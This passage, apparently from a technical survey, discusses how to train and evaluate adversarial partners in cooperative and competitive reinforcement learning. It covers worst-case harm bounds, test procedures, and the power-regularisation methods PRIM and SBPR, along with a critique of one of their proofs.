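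Gleave and colleagues deliberately studied only zero-sum games. They note that in a collaborative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable because it has to rely on others.

### One bad soldier

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to a cooperative team in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The team, two Stalkers and three Zealots in the strategy game StarCraft II, fights a battle for a shared reward. It had been trained with QMIX, in which each unit estimates the value of its own actions and another network combines these estimates into one for the team. Lin and colleagues kept the policies of four units fixed and trained an adversary to control one Stalker and minimise the team's reward. They used a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network.

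They compared it with three simpler ways to misbehave, over 500 games each:

| How the Stalker chooses its actions | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest value by the team's estimate | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest value by its own estimate | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Trained adversary | 9.39 | 0% |

The two "lowest value" rules need no training because they minimise the team's existing value estimates instead of maximising them. But those estimates are based on everyone choosing well afterwards, so an adversary following the rules repeatedly makes the move that would be worst if normal behaviour resumed on the next step. A Stalker that does this walks out of the enemy's sight and hides until the battle is over. The trained Stalker also hides, but it returns once its team is nearly beaten and gets itself killed too, and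 it sometimes lures teammates away. Whole-episode training is used because this behaviour requires planning over many steps.

Random behaviour accounts for 8.90 of the 10.61 points of lost reward, or 84%, so most of the harm came from depriving the team of a fifth fighter rather than from sabotage.

(In the full attack, Lin and colleagues do not control the Stalker directly. They make small changes to its observations so that its own network picks the action the adversary wants. This worked almost as well as direct control.)

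*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) aims for subtler harm by training one adversary to steer its teammates towards actions that are jointly as bad as possible. It reports success in StarCraft II, in simulated robots and with a swarm of real ones. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that this does not establish whether the teammates fail because the adversary misleads them or because they have lost an ally. In its experiments, making a single team member act at random raised the failure rate sharply. The results from StarCraft II give this objection some support. The amount of harm is the same in both cases, but the remedy differs, because training can teach a team not to be misled but may not enable four fighters to do the work of five.

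*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows with a small cooperative game that rewarding an adversary for its partner's failure encourages the cruder kind of harm, in which the adversary sabotages the task whatever the partner does.

### What the adversary can see

Li and Dennis's adversary sees the whole state but must choose its action at the same time as the ego agent. Its training reward also uses the ego agent's critic, which an outsider would not normally have. Gleave and colleagues' attacker can learn only from the victim's behaviour.

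In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) measured how much an adversary gains from seeing its target's internal state. They trained 20 agents to play a football video game, in which each agent controls a team of eleven, and then trained four kinds of adversary against each agent. The first saw only the pitch. The second also saw the target's action probabilities and value estimate. The third saw the activations in the last layer of the target's network, and the fourth saw all of these. The last three all outperformed the first. The two that saw the activations did as well after 5 million training steps as the first did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger.

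In this game the target computes all of these numbers from a view of the pitch that the adversary also has, so in principle they contain nothing new. With them, though, the adversary doesn't have to learn to predict its target. The value estimate is especially useful because, in a zero-sum game, the adversary's own value is roughly the target's with the sign reversed. Li and Dennis use the same relationship when they normalise the reward with V(s). Casper and colleagues point out that using the target's internals favours defenders, since developers can always look inside their own agents and attackers usually can't. An adversary without such access may also make an agent look safer than it is, simply because the adversary has not trained for long enough.

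If the ego agent randomises, an adversary that knows its action in advance has extra information. Sun and Wang therefore treat attackers that see the planned action separately from those that do not.

An attack can remain effective when the adversary has less information. *SUB-PLAY* tested a game in which a team of trained predators chases prey controlled by the attacker. When the prey could see the predators only some of the time, the attack still reduced the predators' performance to about 52% of normal on average. The attack worked even when the prey could not see the predators at all, probably because racing to the edge of the map and staying there is a fairly good strategy that doesn't require seeing them. In some cases, hiding a quarter of the observations made the attack stronger, which the researchers attribute to simpler inputs being easier to learn from.

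Full access therefore suits a developer who wants an upper limit on the harm. To estimate the harm from a partner with a particular set of sensors, the developer should give the adversary only those sensors.

### A target that moves

The discussion of whole-episode training so far has assumed a frozen ego agent. This is realistic for a finished system, as Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then stop changing it. But if the ego agent is still learning, each update may remove an old weakness or create a new one, and what the adversary has learned goes out of date.

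Liu and colleagues give two ways to keep the adversary's policy up to date as the ego agent learns. The safer way is to retrain the adversary to a full best response before every update of the ego agent, but this takes a great deal of computation. The second way takes less. Both agents learn at once, and the adversary has a much higher learning rate, so it is always close to a best response. They prove that, for policies stored as tables and under a condition on how easily the environment can be explored, both methods bring the ego agent on average to within any chosen distance δ of the most robust policy. For the second method, the theory sets learning rates proportional to δ⁴ for the adversary and δ⁸ for the ego agent, so at δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the adversary's learning rate has to be 10,000 times as high.

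Much smaller ratios may be enough in practice. In Kuhn poker, a simplified card game in which an exact best response is easy to calculate, Liu and colleagues found that a sufficiently fast adversary came close to the exact method. In simulated robot wrestling, the scores swung back and forth when both sides learned at the same rate, but settled quickly when the adversary learned faster.

*Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to withstand disturbances, warns that an adversary with a purely zero-sum reward may stop improving, leaving the agent to overfit to a weak opponent. Its adversary gets a separate reward for causing safety failures, in addition to the reward for lowering the robot's return.

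### Training compared with search

| | Exhaustive search | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before the first answer | None | A whole training run |
| Cost for each state | One branch per action, or per joint action | One network query, plus one branch to measure the harm |
| Continuous actions | Only a grid of them | Handles them directly |
| Accuracy | Exact, if the values of the branches are | Approximate, with no guarantee |
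| A state it has not met | Starts again | Generalises from similar states, sometimes wrongly |
| An ego agent that changes | Always uses the current policy | Needs more training |

Li and Dennis describe the adversary as a "fixed cost" that replaces a loop over the actions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes the same pattern for a related attack, in which the adversarial policy is trained first and each attack then requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

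Whether training an adversary takes less compute than searching depends on the number of actions and the number of states to check. Suppose an adversary takes 20 million simulated steps to train, and a training step uses about as much compute as one branch of a search. With six actions, the adversary saves five branches per state, so the savings equal the training compute after 4 million states. If three co-players act together, there are 216 joint actions, and the savings equal the compute for an equally long training run after about 93,000 states. Search is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to inspect a few hundred states of a finished kitchen agent. An adversary is much better suited to a training algorithm that needs a power estimate at every one of millions of steps, although the compute for training it is then not really fixed, because the adversary has to keep training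 for as long as the ego agent does.

Over whole episodes, training an adversary has a greater advantage over dynamic programming, which has to assign a value to every state the game could reach. An adversary trains only in the states that its own play leads to. This allowed Gleave and colleagues to attack humanoid robots, whose joints move continuously, so their states can't all be listed in a table. However, the adversary may never discover a trap far from the states it usually visits.

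Some methods find harmful actions without training an adversary, and so need less computation. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the compromised agents' normal actions and adjusts them in small steps, following a critic's gradient towards the most harmful outcome, rather than trying a list of actions. Between these steps, the healthy agents adjust their own actions slightly to limit the damage. The method needs continuous actions and a critic that is reliable for abnormal ones, and it has to repeat the whole calculation in each state.

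Developers can also save effort by choosing which states to test. Agents that share a reward should roughly agree on how much reward lies ahead. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) therefore compare the agents' value estimates at the start of each possible test and run the test only if the estimates differ by more than a set threshold. In most of their experiments, this exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic search did. They tested only agents that behave normally, but the same filter could pick starting states for a search over hostile actions.

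## How close does a trained adversary come to the true worst case?

A trained adversary is only one of the policies a co-player could follow. The worst-case return is the minimum over all of them, so the ego agent's return against any single adversary μ can't be lower:

**Uᵢ(πᵢ, μ) ≥ min over πⱼ′ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ′)**

Harm is the return with the usual partner minus the return under attack. A trained adversary may not find the worst attack, so the harm it causes is a lower bound on the worst-case harm. Suppose a cook normally earns a return of 200. If an adversary brings this down to 120, the worst-case harm is at least 80, however crudely the tester trained the adversary. If the adversary brings it down only to 195, the worst-case harm could be anywhere from 5 to the full 200. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that the agent is robust, because a badly trained adversary could produce the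 same result.

The bound applies to one kind of attacker at a time, so the tester has to decide what the attacker can see and do before measuring.

*DeepStack* (2017) presents a poker program and tests it against local best response, a method that knows the program's action probabilities and chooses each move as if nobody will bet again. Older programs lose about four times as much to this method as a player who folds every hand. The method lost to DeepStack. The researchers concluded that either DeepStack was much harder to exploit or its weaknesses would take a deeper search to find.

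### Games with a known answer

In some games, researchers can calculate the true worst case and measure how much of it an adversary finds. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) did this in *Approximate Exploitability*. Their adversary combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it predicts the target's replies using the target's own policy. They compared the adversary's winnings, summed over both player positions, with those of a perfect opponent.

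| Game | Target | Share of the perfect opponent's winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Plays at random | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained player | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Plays at random | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained player | 93% |
| Texas hold'em with simplified betting | Always folds | 100% |
| Texas hold'em with simplified betting | Always calls | 69% |
| Texas hold'em with simplified betting | Plays at random | 99% |

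When Timbers and colleagues replaced the network with a table, the adversary achieved 97% of the true worst case in Liar's Dice and almost 100% in Leduc poker against an opponent that played at random. So the method worked well in these small games, and most of the shortfall came from the network's approximations.

The learned adversary's 69% against a player who always calls is less reassuring, because few targets are simpler. Local best response found 99% against that player, because it assumes that nobody will bet again, which is correct here. But it found only 65% against random play, where the learned adversary did very well. A tester using only one of the two methods would have missed about a third of the exploitable winnings against one of the two players.

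Strong opponents that weren't trained to exploit a particular player give a much poorer estimate of its worst case than a learned adversary does. In Leduc poker, a near-optimal player won 0.72 per game from the trained player in the table, while the learned adversary won about 2.2 and the best possible opponent against that player would have won about 2.4. The near-optimal player won less because its strategy was designed to play well in general and didn't target the trained player's particular mistakes.

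### When a critic estimates the harm

The one-sided bound assumes that the tester measures the ego agent's actual return. An estimate of one-step power usually relies on the critic instead, and then the error can go either way. If e is the amount by which the critic overrates a state, the error in the estimated harm of an action is

**γ × ( e(state after normal behaviour) − e(state after the deviation) )**

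In the worked example of the onion cook and the ruined soup, γ was 0.9, and the critic valued the next state at 60 if the partner walked on and 40 if it added a tomato. The estimated loss was therefore 0.9 × (60 − 40) = 18. The estimate would fall to 9 if the critic valued the state after the tomato at 50, and rise to 27 if it valued that state at 30.

The estimated harm also tends to be too high, because an adversary rewarded for low values seeks out states that the critic underrates. Suppose waiting beside the pot leads to a state worth 58, but the critic values it at 35. The adversary learns to wait, and the estimated harm is 22.5, although the real loss from waiting is 1.8. An exhaustive search that uses the same critic will produce the same wrong estimate every time.

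A tester can restore the one-sided bound by using the critic only to choose the action, then simulating the rest of the episode to measure the loss. The chosen action may not be the worst one, but the measured loss is real, apart from sampling noise.

Other methods compute a lower bound on the worst-case return. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) study an attacker that slightly alters what an agent observes. They calculate a set containing every action the attacker could trick the agent into taking, then find the lowest return possible if the attacker could choose freely from that set. The set may include actions the attacker couldn't actually cause, so this return is at or below the true worst case. The true value would lie between this return and the one a trained attacker achieves. But Liang and colleagues train a network to estimate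 the lower bound, and an inaccurate estimate can be above the true worst case.

### Learned adversary against exhaustive search in the kitchen

Li and Dennis compared learning with search in their two-recipe kitchen. They trained cooks to maximise task reward minus 0.25 times the power their partner held over them, summed over the episode. They then removed one component of the method at a time. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs. "Score" is the penalised objective, so higher is better.

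| Version | Task reward | Power over cook 0 | Power over cook 1 | Score, cook 0 | Score, cook 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, learned adversary | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 9.2 | 76.6 ± 18.6 | 72.9 ± 2.2 | 75.2 ± 4.7 |
| Exhaustive search instead | 94.5 ± 0.2 | 93.6 ± 20.3 | 97.4 ± 27.1 | 71.1 ± 5.1 | 70.1 ± 6.6 |
| Adversary's reward without V(s) | 94.3 ± 0.1 | 80.8 ± 14.5 | 59.1 ± 17.2 | 74.0 ± 3.5 | 79.5 ± 4.3 |
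| Full rollouts instead of the critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No penalty for power | 104.9 ± 0.2 | 217.1 ± 47.9 | 203.8 ± 26.1 | 50.6 ± 12.1 | 53.9 ± 6.6 |

Cooks trained with the learned adversary scored slightly higher than those trained with exhaustive search, by 1.8 and 5.1 points. With five runs each, the larger gap is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Li and Dennis expected the two versions to perform alike because they introduced the adversary only to save time.

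The nearly equal scores are weaker evidence of the adversary's accuracy than they appear. They measure the cooks at the end of training, and the cooks may turn out much the same even if the adversary often misses the worst action. The third row suggests this can happen. Without the V(s) term, the adversary learned poorly in the state where the tomato cook could ruin the onion cook's soup, yet these cooks got the highest scores in the table. A direct test would compare the adversary's chosen action with the worst action in each state.

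The comparison also covers only six actions, and an adversary choosing at random would pick the worst of six about 17% of the time. Li and Dennis recommend learning for large or continuous sets of actions but did not test it on them. In a test with 216 joint actions, for example, random choice would find a single worst action less than 0.5% of the time, and exhaustive search could still check the result.

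The fourth row is the full-rollout version that was too slow to learn the task. Its power figures are zero only because the cook earns no reward for a partner to take away.

An adversary can be too strong early in training. Li and Dennis built a version of the kitchen in which mixing ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. In one of their methods, an adversary occasionally takes over the partner's action during training. When they replaced the learning adversary with one that always chose "interact", the action that sets off explosions, task reward fell from 105.0 to 65.5 ± 16.2 over three runs. They explain that a learning adversary is harmless at first, which gives the cooks time to learn to make soup before the explosions start. An adversary that starts weak can therefore help training, although it can't be used to measure harm while it is still weak.

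### Adversaries left over from training

If developers reuse the adversary from training for the final test, it may fall short of the worst case because it learned from earlier versions of the agent.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, put a limit on how much this can matter. Let ε be the largest divergence, in any state, between the ego agent's intended policy and the one the adversary trains against. (They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Let R be the largest difference between the two players' rewards at any step. Then the best results an adversary could achieve against the two policies differ by at most

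**γ × √(2 ln 2) × R × √ε / (1 − γ)²**

The theorem is useful because this limit shrinks to zero as the policies converge. By the same reasoning, an adversary that was perfect against the old policy could fall short of the worst case against the new one by up to twice the limit.

For long tasks, the theorem is useful only if the ego agent's policy barely changes. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the adversary's result must lie between −100 and 100, so two results can never differ by more than 200. The theorem's limit reaches about 200 when an ego agent that chose evenly between two actions shifts to choosing one of them 51% of the time, so the theorem guarantees nothing for larger changes. Bui and colleagues illustrate the danger with rock-paper-scissors. An adversary that trains against a player who always chooses rock will learn to play paper and win every game, then lose every game if the player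 switches to scissors.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (MIR3) found such failures in practice. It proposes a defence that needs no adversary in training and compares it with four earlier defences, including RoM-Q. For the final test, the researchers froze each team and trained a new adversary against it. They trained every team from five random starting points and had the adversary control each member in turn. They gave the StarCraft II teams extra units because a single hostile unit made the battles unwinnable.

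The earlier defences performed well against the adversaries used in their training but failed against the new ones. The researchers suggest that RoM-Q may never find any attacker's strongest attack because it divides its training among many possible attackers. They suggest that the other three defences fail because they treat every teammate as a potential adversary that can depart from its usual behaviour only within a limit. If the limit is small, the team trains against attacks that are too mild, and if it is large, the team becomes too cautious to fight well.

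These researchers were promoting a rival defence, and they did not test the two explanations separately. But the pattern also appears in Go, a very different setting. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to protect superhuman Go programs, including repeated rounds of training against new adversaries. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same "cyclic" strategy that had beaten the programs before, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples of the strategy but not the strategy in general.

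Adversaries left over from training are poor tests, but training against a learning opponent can still help. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies teams in which some members may take more than their share, and audits each finished policy with a new free-rider trained to exploit it. Teams trained against learning free-riders scored about 1.2 to 1.5 on the paper's measure of exploitation, where lower is better, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for teams trained against a fixed one. The choice among several schemes for training the free-riders made little difference.

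### Why a clean record is not a test

Operators might hope to learn how vulnerable a team is by watching it work, especially if they suspect that an attacker is already present. The two problems with identical records that Sun and Wang constructed show that this can fail. To put a figure on what stays hidden, Sun and Wang measure a learning team over K episodes by its security regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the safest possible policy in the worst case. If v* is the best worst-case return any policy can guarantee, W(πₖ) is the worst-case return of the policy used in episode k, and mₖ is its expected return under the attack that actually took place, then

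**Σ (v\* − W(πₖ)) = Σ (v\* − mₖ) + Σ (mₖ − W(πₖ))**

Sun and Wang give a learning algorithm that limits how fast the first sum on the right can grow, whatever the attacker does. The second sum, which they call the response gap, is how much less harm the attack did than the worst possible one would have. It can't be negative, for the same reason that a trained adversary can't understate the ego agent's worst-case return. The team may not be able to work out the size of the gap from its records.

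Suppose a cook can use the left pot or the right pot, and a compromised partner can ruin soup in one of them but has never done so. Every soup has succeeded, so the records are the same whichever pot is at risk. The cook should always use the safe pot, but however the cook divides 100 soups between the two, at least 50 are exposed either in the case where the left pot is vulnerable or in the case where the right one is. The same reasoning applies to Sun and Wang's pair of problems. Whatever learning algorithm the team uses, it loses nothing to the actual attack, but its expected security regret is at least K/2 in one of the two problems, even if the team knows which member is compromised.

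If the attacker always chooses the most harmful attack, the response gap is zero. The average shortfall per episode of Sun and Wang's algorithm then shrinks towards zero as K grows, although the algorithm depends on a planning step for which they give no efficient method. If the attacks are only close to the worst, the differences add up in the regret. Real attackers have no reason to reveal the worst case. A developer with a simulator can supply the missing information by training adversaries against the current policy, and better adversaries make the gap smaller.

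### Where to start the tests

An agent may be safe from one starting position and vulnerable from another, so testers must also choose where each test begins. One option is to skip starts where the agents' value estimates roughly agree, as Gross and colleagues do. This only works for a team in which each agent has its own estimates. For each pair of agents, they take the difference between the highest returns the two expect, then add up these differences and skip the start if the total is below a threshold. They use 25 trial episodes to set the threshold so that roughly one start in ten exceeds it. The check needs only one pass through each agent's network.

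They applied this filter to random starts and to a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the starting positions that led to the worst results. An episode counted as a failure if its reward fell in about the lowest 5% of rewards under random testing. The table gives the percentage of executed episodes that failed.

| Task and training | Random | Random, filtered | Genetic | Genetic, filtered |
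|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker guides listener to a landmark, separate networks | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Two agents cover landmarks, separate networks | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Three agents cover landmarks, shared network | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Knight and wizard fight zombies, shared network | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

In the first task, the filtered genetic search found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. In the third, the filter discarded most of the failures the genetic search would have found. In the fourth, the filter made no difference, because the agents' starting positions accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in reward.

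Gross and colleagues also checked when the disagreement appears. In the second task, it was present at the start in 22% of failures, appeared only later in the episode in 60%, and never appeared in 18%. In the zombie game, it never appeared in between 63% and 85% of failures. The method needs well-trained value estimates. With some partly trained agents, filtered random testing found fewer failures than unfiltered testing.

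These failures involve no hostile partner, so they do not measure the harm one could do. A low reward may not be a coordination failure, since one agent may have played badly. A tester who uses the filter to choose an adversary's starting positions would also need to run the usual partner from those positions, to avoid attributing to the adversary failures that would have happened anyway. Some tests should still start from unfiltered positions, because agents can agree completely about a future that a hostile partner can prevent.

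### A sound test procedure

1. **Freeze the ego agent.** The tester stops all learning and fixes the policy, including any memory the agent carries between steps. *UACER* (2025), which trains simulated robots to resist disturbances, tests its finished agents this way, with a dedicated adversary trained against each one.

2. **Define the attacker.** This means deciding which co-players it may control, for how long, and what it can see. If any team member could be compromised, each one needs its own attack. The MIR3 researchers did this but then averaged the results over members, which hides the most dangerous one.

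3. **Train several new adversaries.** Suppose each training run has a 30% chance of finding a serious weakness. Five independent runs would all miss it 17% of the time, and twenty would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. Runs of the same method may share a blind spot, however, so the tester should vary the learning settings and the method too. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent often produced weak ones against another. They trained 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier work. Their attackers alter observations rather than control a partner, but adversarial partners also depend on training settings.

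4. **Check the adversaries against search.** In a kitchen small enough for dynamic programming, the tester can calculate the exact worst case and see how much of it the same training method finds. In the full-sized kitchen, exhaustive search over single actions is still practical from a sample of states. Whole-episode harm is never smaller than one-step power from the same state, so an adversary that does less harm over a whole episode than the best single action needs more training. The same is true of one that does less harm than a partner acting at random.

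5. **Measure the strongest adversary again and report its result.** The lowest of many noisy averages is partly low by luck, so the tester should run the strongest adversary on new episodes and use only those for the final figure. The result should be stated as a minimum, such as "a hostile partner can cost this agent at least 80", along with the number of adversaries, the training each received and how close the method came to the exact answer in the small kitchen.

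## How does the harm estimate shape training against single-step deviations?

A developer who can estimate how much a partner could take from an agent can also train the agent to keep that amount small. Li and Dennis do this by subtracting power from the return the agent learns to maximise:

**Gᵢ(s) = Uᵢ(s) − λ × Σₜ power(i, j | sₜ)**

Uᵢ(s) is the ordinary task return from state s, and the sum runs over the states sₜ that normal play passes through from s onward. The weight λ sets the penalty for each point of power. With λ = 0.25, the agent will give up one point of task return to remove more than four points of power. Li and Dennis call the method power regularisation.

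In the Attack-Defense game, X normally earns 3, but the partner can take all of it, so X is worth 3 − 3λ. Y earns 2 whatever the partner does. The agent therefore prefers Y once λ exceeds one third.

Li and Dennis also designed a larger version of the game, with a more gradual choice between reward and safety. The ranges of λ in the last column follow from their payoffs.

| Action | Usual return | Worst return | Power | Best action if λ is |
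|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | above 1 |

A λ above 1 makes no sense here. In a one-step game, the objective equals (1 − λ) times the usual return plus λ times the worst return, so any λ above 1 rewards the agent for doing worse when nothing goes wrong. The agent would then choose E over D, even though both have the same worst case and D normally earns more.

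With more than two agents, the penalty has to combine the power of several co-players. Li and Dennis take the average and leave the best choice to future work. A penalty on average power gives the agent no reason to avoid depending on a single partner, although Li and Dennis set out to prevent such dependence. In their Coin Division game, one agent divides five coins among bins and three others can accept or reject the contents. Suppose the divider puts all five coins in a bin it shares with the first accepter. Each coin there is worth 2 if the accepter agrees, which happens 90% of the time, so the divider expects 9. The first accepter could destroy all of that and the other two none of it, so the average power is 3. If the divider moves two coins to a similar bin shared with the second accepter, the powers become 5.4, 3.6 and 0, and the average is still 3. A penalty on the largest power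 would favour the split.

### Why one failure must not buy more trust

A simpler objective would penalise power only in the state where the episode starts. Li and Dennis reject this because the agent would stop being careful as soon as a partner had failed.

Suppose a partner can finish a job at once, which earns both agents 10, or refuse, in which case the two play Attack-Defense. Let λ be 0.5. At the start, the partner's power is 10 minus whatever the ego agent would earn after a refusal. If the ego agent plans to play X after a refusal, it expects to earn 3 from that game, so the plan is worth 10 − 0.5 × 7 = 6.5. If it plans to play Y, it expects to earn 2, so the plan is worth 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. The ego agent therefore plans to play X, the risky action, against a partner that has just refused to finish the job.

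After one deviation, the agent has no training incentive to guard against another. The states that follow affect the objective only through the worst-case return, which is calculated assuming no second deviation, so the agent raises that return by earning as much task reward as possible in those states. Li and Dennis give the example of a team that avoids forming a fragile assembly line until one member fails, and then forms one.

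They therefore reapply the objective in every state, including states that normal play never reaches. Once the partner has refused, X is worth 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and Y is worth 2, so the agent plays Y.

### PRIM and SBPR

Li and Dennis give two algorithms, which train the adversary in the same way but use it differently. The first, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), adds the penalty to the reward at every step:

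1. The agents act in state s. The simulator returns the ego agent's reward r and the next state s′.
2. The simulator goes back to s and repeats the step with the adversary's action in place of the partner's. This gives a reward rₐ and a next state s′ₐ.
3. The estimated power is (r + γV(s′)) − (rₐ + γV(s′ₐ)), where V is the ego agent's critic.
4. The ego agent receives r minus λ times this estimate, and play continues from s′ as if the deviation had never happened.

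The definition of power averages over all the actions the agents might take in a state, but PRIM uses the actions they actually took. PPO learns by comparing the actions in a batch, so the harm estimate has to reflect which of them left the agent more exposed.

The second algorithm, Sample-Based Power Regularization (SBPR), exposes the ego agent to the adversary's actions during training instead of adding a penalty term. At the start of each episode, it picks an ego agent and one co-player. At each step, the adversary's action replaces the co-player's with probability p, and the episode continues from the result. Only the ego agent learns from that episode. SBPR is simpler because training the ego agent no longer requires the simulator to go back and play a step twice.

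In a one-step game, the two algorithms have exactly the same objective if p = λ. SBPR's expected return is

**(1 − p) × usual return + p × worst return = usual return − p × power**

This is why the penalty in the Attack-Defense game favours Y when λ is above one third, which is also the probability of attack above which Y is the better choice. Li and Dennis tested both algorithms on the larger Attack-Defense game and on Coin Division, and found that both chose the best action for every value of λ tested between 0 and 1.

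### When deviations can recur

Over many steps, the two objectives differ. Leaving out the averages over chance events, the penalised objective obeys

**G(s) = r + γG(s′) − λ × [ (r + γU(s′)) − (rₐ + γU(s′ₐ)) ]**

while the return that SBPR maximises obeys

**H(s) = r + γH(s′) − p × [ (r + γH(s′)) − (rₐ + γH(s′ₐ)) ]**

The first equation measures each deviation by its effect on U, the task return if no agent deviates again. The second measures it by its effect on H, which allows for more deviations later.

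Suppose a soup worth 20 will be ready in ten steps, and the partner could ruin it at any of them. The partner's power is 20 at each step, so the penalised objective subtracts λ × 200. With λ = 0.25, the soup is worth 20 − 50 = −30, and the agent does better by making no soup, because the penalty counts the same soup ten times. Under SBPR with p = 0.25, the soup survives all ten steps with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so its expected value is 1.1 and making it is still better than making none. With λ and p both at 0.01, the two values are almost equal, at 18 and 18.1.

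SBPR can also account for dangers that the penalty misses, such as the earlier trap, which takes two wrong steps in a row. If the ego agent loses 100 in the trap, the first wrong step already carries an expected loss of 100p under SBPR, because the partner gets to take the second with probability p. This gives the agent some reason to avoid the trap.

However, PRIM as printed does not quite optimise the penalised objective. Its critic learns from the penalised reward, so V in step 3 estimates G instead of U. Replacing U with G inside the bracket of the first equation gives the second equation, with λ in place of p. With an accurate critic and adversary, the printed algorithm therefore has the same objective as SBPR over any number of steps, although Li and Dennis describe PRIM's reward as "precisely the power regularization objective". If their code followed the printed version, any difference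 in results comes from how well each algorithm learns.

SBPR's objective closely resembles a single-agent one. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) study an agent whose action an adversary replaces with probability α at every step, as when something suddenly pushes a robot. They prove that some deterministic policy is optimal in this setting, and that their methods converge to the best achievable worst-case value. Only one side acts at each step in their setting, so the agent has nothing to gain by being unpredictable. The result on deterministic policies does not carry over to partners, because a cook and a hostile partner act at the same moment and the cook may gain by randomising.

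### Does a stable outcome exist?

Each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the agents might keep adjusting to one another forever. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any finite game with fixed payoffs for each combination of actions. But the power penalty depends on the agents' whole policies, including what they would do after a deviation, so the theorem does not apply directly.

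Li and Dennis state that an equilibrium still exists for any λ and any finite game. They call it a power regularising equilibrium, a set of policies in which each agent's policy is the best penalised response to the others from every state. Their proof replaces the penalty with extra players in a "p-adversarial game". In this game, an adversary interferes in an episode with probability p, controlling one co-player for a single step chosen at random from the episode's T steps. Li and Dennis argue that when p = λ, an agent's expected return in this game equals its penalised return in the original. They then construct an equilibrium by working backwards from the last step.

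The claimed equality is wrong by a factor of T. The adversary interferes at most once per episode, so its chance of acting at any given step is p/T, and the expected return is

**U(s) − (p/T) × Σₜ power(sₜ)**

With p = λ, the penalty therefore has weight λ/T. In the ten-step soup example with p = 0.25, the soup is worth 15 in this game but −30 under the penalty. The proof keeps λ/T in front of the power term until its last line, where the factor 1/T disappears without explanation. Setting p = λT would restore the equality, but p is a probability, so this works only when λT is at most 1. In the 105-step kitchen, that limits λ to about 0.0095. The main experiment uses λ = 0.25, which would require p to be about 26.

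The algorithms do not depend on this equality. SBPR randomly decides at each step whether the adversary interferes, so with p = 0.25 the adversary acts about 26 times in an episode rather than at most once.

The existence result does not require the equality either. The proof works backwards, so when it reaches a given state, the values of all later states are already fixed. The choice in that state is then a one-step game, and one can add a player for each adversary whose only aim is to lower its ego agent's return. Every payoff is now an ordinary average over the players' actions, multiplied by constants such as λ, so Nash's theorem applies even if λ is not a probability.

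Ganzfried (2022) uses the same device for single-move games in *Safe Equilibrium*. The opponent is hostile with probability ε and otherwise self-interested, which for the ego agent is the same as a power penalty with λ = ε. To prove that an equilibrium exists, he splits each player into a hostile copy and a self-interested copy and applies Nash's theorem to the resulting four-player game. In one example, Chicken, two drivers head for a one-lane bridge, and a crash gives each a payoff of −10. In the mixed equilibrium, a driver swerves 90% of the time. Once the chance of a hostile opponent exceeds 10%, the driver should always swerve.

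An equilibrium can be hard to find even when it is known to exist. Ganzfried proves that computing a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. In *Roping in Uncertainty*, McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) study Markov games in which the rules or rewards are uncertain separately in each state. They show that finding a robust equilibrium is equivalent to finding an ordinary equilibrium of a suitably penalised game. This is also hard in general, even for one-step zero-sum games with uncertain rewards, but they identify a class of games that can be solved efficiently.

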